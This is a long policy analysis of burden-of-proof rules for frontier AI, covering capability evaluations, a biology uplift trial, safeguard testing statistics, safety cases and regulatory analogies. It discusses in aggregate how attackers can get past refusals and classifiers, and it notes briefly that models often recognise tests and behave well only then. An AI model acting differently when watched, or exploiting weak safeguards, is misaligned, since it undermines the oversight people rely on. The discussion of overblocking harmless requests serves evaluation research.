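A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability, or that the model has the capability but safeguards stop people from using it. Testers check the first claim by switching the safeguards off and trying as hard as they can to make the model do something dangerous. They check the second by leaving the safeguards on and trying to defeat them.

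If a model lacks a dangerous capability, it matters little whether someone steals the model or tricks it into ignoring its rules. A developer that relies on safeguards instead has to keep its filters running, its accounts monitored and its files secure for as long as the model exists. Anthropic's safety claim for its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5.2, relies on safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Mythos.

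Safeguards can fail without anyone attacking them. Anthropic runs its models with classifiers, separate programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on traffic from the company's contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Any safety argument that assumed the classifiers covered all traffic was wrong during those eleven months.

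### What capability evaluations measure

A capability evaluation can more easily prove that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model discovered two previously unknown software flaws during a test and used them in an attack. This result proves that Astra can find such flaws. If it had found none, the test would not have proved that it couldn't, because a better prompt or better tools might still have helped it succeed.

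Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a typical set of biological tests. They concern two thresholds:

- A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
- It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

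Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, on which experts averaged 0.22. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order, meeting every criterion for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic plans to drop that test because a high score may not mean the designs would work in a laboratory.

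For CB-2, Anthropic relied more on human judgment. In one exercise, five teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists instead. Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. But other testers found that it produced few original ideas, guessed at quantities and made mistakes that only experts would notice. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2.

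That may well be the right conclusion, but it is hard for an outsider to check. In an independent review, MCNAIR noted how much the decision depends on tests run by people. When Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but asked what result would have changed the company's mind (Mowshowitz, 2026, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). That question matters because a burden of proof means little unless someone has said in advance what would count as failing to meet it. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

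Tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered improvements in its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Once every new model gets nearly full marks, a test cannot show how much more dangerous the latest one is. Models also often recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

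### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to test whether AI helps people make a virus is to give AI to some people and not others, then compare how they do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

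Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, with safety training but no instructions on how to do the work. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

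AI users did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86%.

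The trial therefore did not show that the models were safe. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few people finished that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% in the share who finish.

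The government could not prove from these data that AI helps novices make viruses, and developers could not prove that it doesn't double novices' chances of success, so whichever side bore the burden of persuasion would lose.

The trial weakens one argument for presuming danger. The models in it had beaten experts on written biology tests, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Many participants who used AI got wrong DNA sequences from the models and could not tell they were wrong. High test scores may therefore overstate how much a model helps a beginner. But a more skilled user might catch those mistakes, and the trial used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

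### How many clean tests are enough?

Developers can run many more tests on safeguards than on people. For both, if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If a safeguard blocks all 300 attacks in a test, the bound is about 1%. A bound of one in a million would take about three million attacks, all blocked.

A 1% failure rate may sound low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a

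1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

chance of getting through at least once. So a developer whose safeguard has passed 300 tests cannot rule out that a persistent attacker would defeat it. The developer can respond by closing accounts that keep trying, which makes monitoring as important as the filter itself.

Three million automated tests at 10 cents each would cost $300,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. But it is hard to make the tests independent and realistic. If the prompts only reword 30 basic tricks, and rewording never changes the result, three million tests are no more informative than 30, and the bound on the failure rate is 10%. Real attackers also use tricks that the developer has not thought of. For questions that require laboratory experiments, running three million trials is not feasible.

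OpenAI's figures for Astra show why developers combine several safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. If 8.5% of attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI adds classifiers and other monitoring. If these caught 99% of what the model let through, the overall failure rate would drop to about 1 in 1,200. But this estimate assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and a request that looks innocent enough to get past the model may get past the classifiers too.

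### Safety cases

Because no single test is enough, some researchers want developers to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded and killed 167 people.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not help an amateur make a dangerous virus", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The developer might argue that its tests cover every skill an amateur would need, that testers got the model to do its best, and that nobody could improve the model much after release. A reviewer can challenge the weakest step. The 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes three kinds of argument: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls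 would stop it, and that it can be trusted even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the paper adds a fourth, which relies on the judgment of trustworthy AI advisers.

Long arguments can easily fail, though. If a case has five independent steps, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 77%. Writers of safety cases may also look mainly for evidence that supports the conclusion they want. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people, although it had a recently completed safety case. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

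Outside reviewers can check a developer's case that its model is safe. METR (2026), a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR had access to some unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim could still have been true, but a regulator who placed the burden of persuasion on Anthropic would have had to reject the argument.

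Such reviews are mostly voluntary. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review of any risk report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it did not request one for the August report. New York and California dropped mandatory outside evaluation from their AI laws before passing them, though CSIS notes that Illinois kept it.

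### What companies do when they cannot rule out danger

Some companies already place the burden of proof on themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological and similar weapons. It added stronger safeguards even though it had not shown that the model was dangerous.

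Under this private rule, a company that cannot show that a capability is absent may still release the model if it shows that safeguards contain the capability. This makes the rule much easier to follow than a ban, but the release decision depends more on evidence about the safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The current version relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports covering all the company's models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the rewrite broke promises that people had relied on in making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Flexibility has some merit when tests go out of date within months, but it also allows a company to lower the standard when a model is about to fail.

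OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, works in a similar way. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level none of its earlier models had reached. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level and that the new safeguards were good enough to release it.

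| Threshold | What the model can do | Company's judgment in 2026 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic training make known weapons | Treats its top models as having crossed it | Classifiers, access controls and protection against theft |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Not crossed | Extra limits on risky biology research anyway |
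| OpenAI, Critical (cybersecurity) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Crossed by Astra | Stronger safeguards during development and before release |

When Anthropic is unsure whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, it assumes that the model has. For CB-2, it can decide that a model has not crossed the threshold even if some doubt remains. There is growing reason for caution about CB-2. In a report quoted by WDBO, Anthropic said its 2025 models were well below the point where they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the evidence for its current models was "no longer certain".

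Doubt is also growing about whether AI is starting to automate AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for this, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. One of its later criteria is whether AI has doubled the company's rate of progress. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. If METR's estimate measures the same thing as the criterion, which it may not, a developer with the burden of persuasion would probably have lost, because the range includes values well above two.

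OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power the government should have to block a model's release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed in June that a federal agency test every frontier model before release. The agency could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the tests overran a deadline. Days later, Anthropic proposed a system like aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release, though its draft bill in October required a court order. Khan also warns that there are no agreed methods yet for measuring several of the risks.

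### Would refusing release prevent the harm?

A rule about release does not cover models that a company uses only internally. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work and it had no plans to sell. Keeping such a model inside the company stops customers from misusing it, but someone could still steal it, or it could act in ways its developer did not intend. The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks and holding back certain larger runs for longer, which a rule about release would not have required.

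Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the developer has to prove that the dangerous capability is absent. A law could forbid a domestic developer to publish such a model but would have little effect on a foreign developer whose files anyone can download. Governments have more control over models that run on a company's own computers. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to block people who were not US citizens from using Fable and Mythos.

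Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting frontier models delays their capabilities by only a few months, because open-weight models and foreign rivals soon catch up. Suppose a model would bring $2 billion a month in benefits and $3 billion a month in expected harm, and a foreign model with the same abilities will appear in six months. Refusing release would save society $6 billion over those six months, and refusing for longer would save nothing more. If the government also used the six months to repair weak systems, so that the expected harm fell to $1 billion a month, society would be $2 billion better off in every later month than it would have been without the repairs.

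Refusing release may also slow the rivals down. Developers can train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, and Anthropic has described a covert, "industrial-scale" campaign to copy one of its models this way. Outsiders can't do this without access to the stronger model. This is a good argument for delaying release, but its strength depends on how much of the rivals' progress comes from copying, which is hard to measure from outside.

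### What delay and overblocking cost

Delaying a model's release also delays its benefits, including its use in defence. A model that can find unknown flaws in browsers can help people fix them. If attackers will have a similar model within months, each week of delay leaves defenders less time to fix those flaws first.

Companies reduce this drawback by giving defenders access first. In June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organizations, while everyone else got Fable 5. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first. Staged access makes a presumption of danger easier to justify, because the model can do some good while the developer gathers evidence. But it helps large organizations more than schools or small hospitals, which are unlikely to be in the first group.

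Safeguards also block harmless requests. Suppose a million people each ask a model one question about biology, ten of them want to make a weapon, and a filter blocks 90% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the rest. It stops nine dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

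These delays are short compared with those in drug approval. Less than four weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its decision that the safeguards were good enough. Losing a few weeks of benefits is easy to justify if the delay reduces the risk of a catastrophe even slightly. Waiting years for proof that current tests cannot provide would be much harder to justify.

### Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about approval for AI

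Daniel Carpenter defends drug approval because it creates knowledge and trust, but he is doubtful about copying it for AI. In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, he and Carson Ezell argue that a simple version would fit frontier models poorly, for four main reasons.

The product that a developer must prove safe is hard to define. A pill stays the same after approval, but other companies can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear how much change should require a new approval. Several companies may also share responsibility, since one may train the model, another adapt it and a third sell it to the public.

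Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. Drug regulators usually know which outcomes to look for and can estimate how likely they are. With a frontier model, nobody may be able to list the possible harms, let alone estimate their probabilities. Finally, harm from a model could spread to millions of people who never use it, whereas a drug trial measures what happens to the patients who take the drug.

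The last point supports stricter control as much as it weighs against approval, since buyers have little reason to demand safety for other people. But it means that a trial with volunteers, like the one by Hong and colleagues, can measure only part of the risk.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they think regulators could learn from lighter rules first, while tests improve. Supporters of approval largely accept this order. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends that governments seriously consider an approval regime, but lists steps they should pursue before applying one to frontier models. It mentions that the FDA has already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Most of these devices, however, have a narrow medical purpose, so a trial can test them for it.

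A regulator could start by requiring developers to provide evidence of safety, even if it isn't conclusive. They would have to publish their tests, explain their reasoning and let outsiders check it. The regulator would then learn which tests predict real harm before it had to refuse a model because of a test result.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's case against precaution

Kapoor and Narayanan object to even temporary limits on what companies can release if governments rely on them as the main defence. Such limits act on harms that have not happened and restrict companies instead of the criminals who misuse the models. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that enforcement would expand from closed models to open-weight ones and eventually to research. They also object when governments impose limits through emergency powers.

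History partly supports them. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals could use it, and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Tools that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them well.

They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand an attack, whichever model the attacker used. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying people to report flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids. In their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they make resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks and argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI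 would make matters worse.

Supporters of precaution can answer that encryption never threatened to cause a pandemic, so its history is little help in deciding how to treat a model that might. An approval law passed by Congress would also be ordinary democratic legislation, so the objection to emergency powers would not apply. The objection to restricting companies because of other people's crimes remains, though the law already limits who can sell explosives and dangerous drugs for similar reasons.

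The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses, starting with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in effect that their argument about misuse never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker can use a new model at once. But that speed is also a problem for resilience, because hospitals and power companies need money, staff and often new laws to improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at organizing such improvements, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

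Resilience looks more promising against cyberattacks than against a new virus, because a repaired flaw stays repaired, while even a fast response to a virus takes months. Screening DNA orders is worthwhile whoever bears the burden of proof, and if it worked well enough, developers could more easily show that their models were safe to release.

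## When the burden of proof protects established firms

A company that has to prove its product safe must pay for the proof before the product earns anything. Large companies can usually afford this more easily than small ones, so a rule meant to protect the public may also protect established firms from competitors. Opponents of AI licensing often raise this objection. To judge it, one needs to know how the burden shuts rivals out, because overly expensive proof and overly slow reviews need different remedies.

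### How a burden can shut out rivals

The simplest way a burden of proof protects established firms is by imposing a fixed cost. If proving a product safe costs $20 million regardless of a company's size, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million. A cost of $20 million is realistic for medical devices. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites average costs of $24 million for a device that takes the 510(k) route and $75 million for one that needs full approval. Those averages come from a survey of manufacturers, who had reason to overstate their costs.

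Waiting also costs money. A start-up that spends $3 million a month needs $18 million to survive a six-month review and $54 million for an eighteen-month one, while an established company can cover its expenses with revenue from its other products. Even without corruption, the regulator may review the established company's application faster, because it has seen the company's earlier applications and knows how far to trust its data.

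Many rules exempt products already on sale, as chemical laws long did, so a company with a new product has to prove something that the makers of older rival products never had to. Established firms may also hold data that a newcomer can't get, such as ten years of accident records. They can also influence the standard by sending experts to every consultation to argue for tests that their own products already pass.

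A rule that drives out some small competitors may still be a good one, since their products may have been unsafe. Studies are therefore most useful when they measure safety as well as competition, but few do.

### Small companies under drug and device rules

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated how the FDA's rules affected drug companies of different sizes, measured by research spending. Like Grabowski and colleagues' earlier study, it used Britain as a comparison. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating" losses of research productivity. The largest companies' productivity fell only moderately, and they apparently gained more from weaker competition than they lost.

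This is good evidence that a burden of proof can leave large companies better off. The British comparison is imperfect because American rules also affected British companies that wanted to sell in the United States. This would make the estimates too low, as Danzon and Keuffel (2014) point out in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* about the earlier study.

But Danzon and Keuffel also note that thousands of small companies later entered the drug industry. Many raise money from investors and then sell or license a promising drug to a large company before the most expensive trials. Requiring expensive proof can therefore leave research open to small firms while large firms keep most of the sales.

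In medical devices, by contrast, the burden falls most heavily on the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that this company waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than later entrants, which implies a wait of about 28 months for the first company and 21 for the others. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

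Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. They fell when the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, by about 40% according to an earlier version of Stern's paper. Much of the pioneers' delay therefore seems to come from working out what evidence the regulator wants, and their competitors benefit from that work. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which would make sense if the extra months hurt companies with little cash most.

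Rogers studied what happens when the FDA reduces the burden of proof. Over several decades, the agency moved some established types of device into a less strict category, at times that manufacturers found hard to predict. Rogers compared these types with similar ones whose category did not change. When the FDA moved moderate-risk devices, such as soft contact lenses, out of the strictest category, patent filings tripled and the number of companies entering the market for the first time rose tenfold. When it exempted low-risk devices from the 510(k) route, first-time entry tripled and the prices of medical procedures using these devices fell by 25%. Smaller and less experienced firms increased their innovation most.

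Serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly in either case, and some adverse events became rarer after the second kind of change. Rogers suggests that liability took the place of regulation. FDA clearance had protected manufacturers from many lawsuits, and losing that protection gave them more reason to make safe products. The improvement was strongest among large firms, which cannot avoid paying a large damages award by going bankrupt.

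These results are evidence against keeping a heavy burden on familiar products. They are a poor guide to new products, because the FDA relaxed the rules only for devices with a record of use, and liability does little to restrain a small developer whose model could cause a catastrophe. Testing can also help a market work. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared devices in the United States and the EU, which had lighter requirements. They found signs that the stricter American tests produced valuable information, and estimated that the American level of testing was close to optimal and that the EU could benefit from more testing.

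### Google and Facebook after the GDPR

A burden of proof can also favour large firms by affecting which suppliers customers choose. Websites share visitors' personal data with the outside companies they use to place adverts or count visitors. Since May 2018, the GDPR has required websites to be able to show that this sharing is lawful. A website may respond by keeping only the suppliers it considers safest.

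*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the technology suppliers of more than 27,000 leading websites. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, measured by the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. Without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen by about 6%.

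A 2022 version, *Privacy & market concentration*, reports that supplier numbers and concentration had both returned to their earlier levels by the end of the year. But concentration in advertising, which had risen by 25% in the first week, was still 6% above its earlier level. Regulators had issued few fines by then, so websites may have panicked in May and later relaxed. New websites and suppliers also kept appearing, which makes the later figures harder to interpret.

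The study measured market shares, not prices, so it does not show whether anyone paid more. The GDPR also does much more than place a burden of proof on companies. Still, the same caution could affect AI. A hospital that might have to justify its choice of model to a court would probably choose one from a well-known developer, even if a small company's model were just as safe.

### Vaping products in the United States

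American tobacco law has used an approval regime since 2009. A company must show that selling a new tobacco product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". According to *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026), an e-cigarette company must in practice show that its product helps adult smokers switch or quit without attracting teenagers. The law exempts products that were on sale in February 2007, including most leading brands of ordinary cigarettes, so its strictest test applies to the products that might replace cigarettes.

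The FDA extended the law to e-cigarettes in 2016, when thousands were already on sale. It tried to postpone the deadline for applications, but a federal court struck down the postponement in 2019, and manufacturers had to apply by September 2020. Since then the agency has acted on applications for nearly 27 million products, according to Koplow (2026), in *CTP Acting Director Statement*. By March 2026 it had authorised 39 e-cigarette products, or fewer than two for every million applications, a figure that GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026) gives. (The GAO is Congress's audit office.)

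That rate overstates how harsh the rule was. Every combination of flavour, strength and bottle size counts as a separate product, and a single company applied for about 4.5 million of them. Applicants pay no fee, because the FDA funds its tobacco work by charging companies that sell cigarettes and other traditional products. The screening condition implies that a regulator should expect many careless applications if it charges nothing for them.

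Three large tobacco companies, British American Tobacco, Altria and Japan Tobacco, own the brands behind 34 of the 39 authorised e-cigarettes. The other five belong to Juul. One of the three companies' brands, NJOY, was independent when the FDA first authorised its products in 2022. Altria bought it the next year for about $2.75 billion. NJOY could evidently meet the burden of proof as a smaller company, but authorisation then made it attractive to Altria.

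Small manufacturers mostly sold flavoured liquids, and the FDA rejected these in bulk. It required evidence that a flavoured product helped adult smokers enough more than a tobacco-flavoured one to make up for its appeal to teenagers. The evidence usually had to come from a trial or a long study of users, which few small companies had run. Juul and NJOY met the requirement for their menthol products.

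In April 2025 the Supreme Court rejected one challenge to these refusals, by manufacturers who argued that the FDA had changed its demands without warning. Manufacturers won with a different argument on 19 August 2026, when the Fifth Circuit held that the agency should have consulted the public before adopting the comparison with tobacco flavours as a general rule (LAW.co, *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA*, 2026). *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the decision covered more than 1.2 million products. The court sent the applications back to the FDA without authorising any of the products.

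The FDA had already made an exception in May, when it authorised four products from Glas, a small company, including the first fruit-flavoured ones. In a three-month study, smokers who tried Glas products were more likely to switch completely, but the mango and blueberry flavours did no better than tobacco flavour. The agency did not require them to do better, because users must unlock each device, which makes teenagers unlikely to use it. This new safeguard replaced evidence that most small firms could not afford to produce. That could help later entrants, if the agency states clearly what kind of lock is enough.

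Meanwhile, most of the more than 6,000 e-cigarette products on sale in June 2024 were unauthorised, according to GAO's *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026). The Justice Department took only 88 enforcement actions in the four fiscal years to 2025, and 50 of those only added a seller to a list of offenders. Burr (2026) puts the illicit share of American e-cigarettes at 86% in *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them*. Burr, a former senator, chairs a coalition that campaigns for easier approval, but GAO's count also suggests a large illegal market.

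The big tobacco companies oppose the FDA's vape review rule, even though it appears to favour them. Subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds have asked a court to overturn it, complaining that slow reviews hold back their products for years while illegal Chinese ones flood the market, as Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports. On 28 September the FDA announced that it was considering changes. In May it had issued guidance that lets companies sell some products while their applications are pending. Richardson (2026) objects in *New FDA Guidance Gives the Tobacco Industry a Free Pass* that the largest companies benefit most from this guidance.

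The approval rule may still have protected teenagers. The share of high school students who had vaped in the past month fell from 27.5% in 2019 to 7.1% in 2025. But Congress also raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in late 2019, and illegal flavoured products remained easy to find, so it is unclear how much of the fall the rule caused.

The burden of proof favoured large companies over small ones that obeyed the law, but it gave neither much protection from sellers that broke the law. Domestic AI developers could similarly have little protection from competing foreign open-weight models.

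### A presumption that applies only to giants

The EU's Digital Markets Act shows that a reversed burden can also help smaller competitors. The Act, which took effect in 2023, restricts how "gatekeepers" run services such as app stores, search engines and social networks. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above a rival's in search results.

Article 3 presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

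1. It had annual turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the service in at least three member states.
2. The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
3. It had that many users in each of the last three years.

The company must itself notify the European Commission. It may argue that, "exceptionally", it is not a gatekeeper despite its size, but the Commission can reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption that it is one. If the arguments meet that standard, the Commission may open a fuller investigation. The Commission can also designate a smaller company as a gatekeeper, but then it has to prove the case without the presumption.

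ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tested this rule after the Commission designated it in September 2023. Its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, so the presumption rested on its market value, which ByteDance said came mainly from its business in China. It also argued that many TikTok users had accounts on other networks, that it had no wider set of linked services to lock users in, and that it was a challenger to Meta and Google.

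In July 2024 the EU's General Court ruled against ByteDance. It held that a high global market value, combined with many European users, reflects a company's financial strength and its potential to earn money from those users. TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but had since grown to about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram in the EU, even though its rivals had launched competing video services. The court found some errors in the Commission's reasoning, but none changed the result. ByteDance appealed.

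Under the ruling, a company must cast serious doubt on the presumption with specific evidence before the Commission has to investigate further. This standard is demanding, but companies can meet it. The Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not important gateways despite their size, and after longer investigations it also excluded Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing.

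Small companies bear none of this burden, and the duties on gatekeepers are meant to help them compete. The design suits competition law because company size is a large part of the problem the Act addresses. It is harder to apply to dangerous capabilities, since a small company's model could help someone build a weapon just as well as a large company's.

### Which AI developers would struggle?

The main American bills use thresholds to try to spare small developers. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. A $20 million assessment would be at most 0.2% of that spending. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending would need only a lighter audit. Even if that audit also cost $20 million, which is unlikely, it would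 be at most 2% of their development spending.

Revenue is a poor measure of size in this industry. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill but points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion before it sold anything and still avoid the strictest duties. King proposes applying them to any company that crosses either threshold. The Digital Markets Act has a similar either-or test, without which ByteDance would have avoided the presumption. The July text allows the government only to raise the bill's computing threshold. King wants the government to be able to lower it too, because better methods may produce the same capabilities with less computing power.

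Supporters of placing the burden of proof on developers of frontier models often reply that computing costs already limit the frontier to a few companies. A 2024 study led by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A company that can raise $1 billion for a training run can probably raise another $20 million to meet the burden of proof.

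This reply is strong for now, but it weakens as older capabilities get cheaper. If the cost of training a model with a given dangerous capability fell by two-thirds each year, a $1 billion model would cost $37 million to reproduce after three years, and the same $20 million proof would add more than half to that cost. A rule based on capability would gradually burden universities and start-ups unless the proof became cheaper too. Exempting them would defeat the rule's purpose if the capability were still dangerous.

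The reply also doesn't cover companies that adapt someone else's model. A start-up might spend $500,000 turning a general model into a legal assistant. A $20 million proof would cost forty times as much as the adaptation, and most of it would repeat tests the original developer had already run.

Copyright rules give large firms a separate advantage. A presumption of use encourages AI providers to buy licences, and large ones have already begun to do so. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with the publisher News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. At $50 million a year, such a licence would take 0.5% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and all the revenue of one earning $50 million. Companies that own large platforms, such as YouTube, also have material that their rivals cannot easily obtain. A royalty set as a share of revenue,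 as in the Indian proposal, would reduce the advantage of large firms because providers with less revenue would pay less.

Open-weight developers have the most difficulty meeting the burden of proof, because they often earn little from their models and cannot rely on safeguards as evidence. Some closed developers would profit from a rule that removed free alternatives to their products, so their arguments need careful examination, but the difference in risk between open and closed models remains. Some open-weight developers are also large, including Meta and several Chinese companies.

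### Do AI companies want the burden?

Established developers that expected a burden of proof to protect them would probably ask for one. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that an agency should license the most capable models. Critics, including the computer scientist Andrew Ng, accused large companies of exaggerating the danger of AI to hold back open-source competitors.

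Their later behaviour fits this theory less well. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although it would have applied only to very expensive models. OpenAI's proposal for federal tests without a power to block models, and the Anthropic draft bill that Hashim criticized as weak, would also keep the burden light for everyone. These positions look more like attempts to weaken the standard than to keep rivals out, and they harm the public more than they harm competitors.

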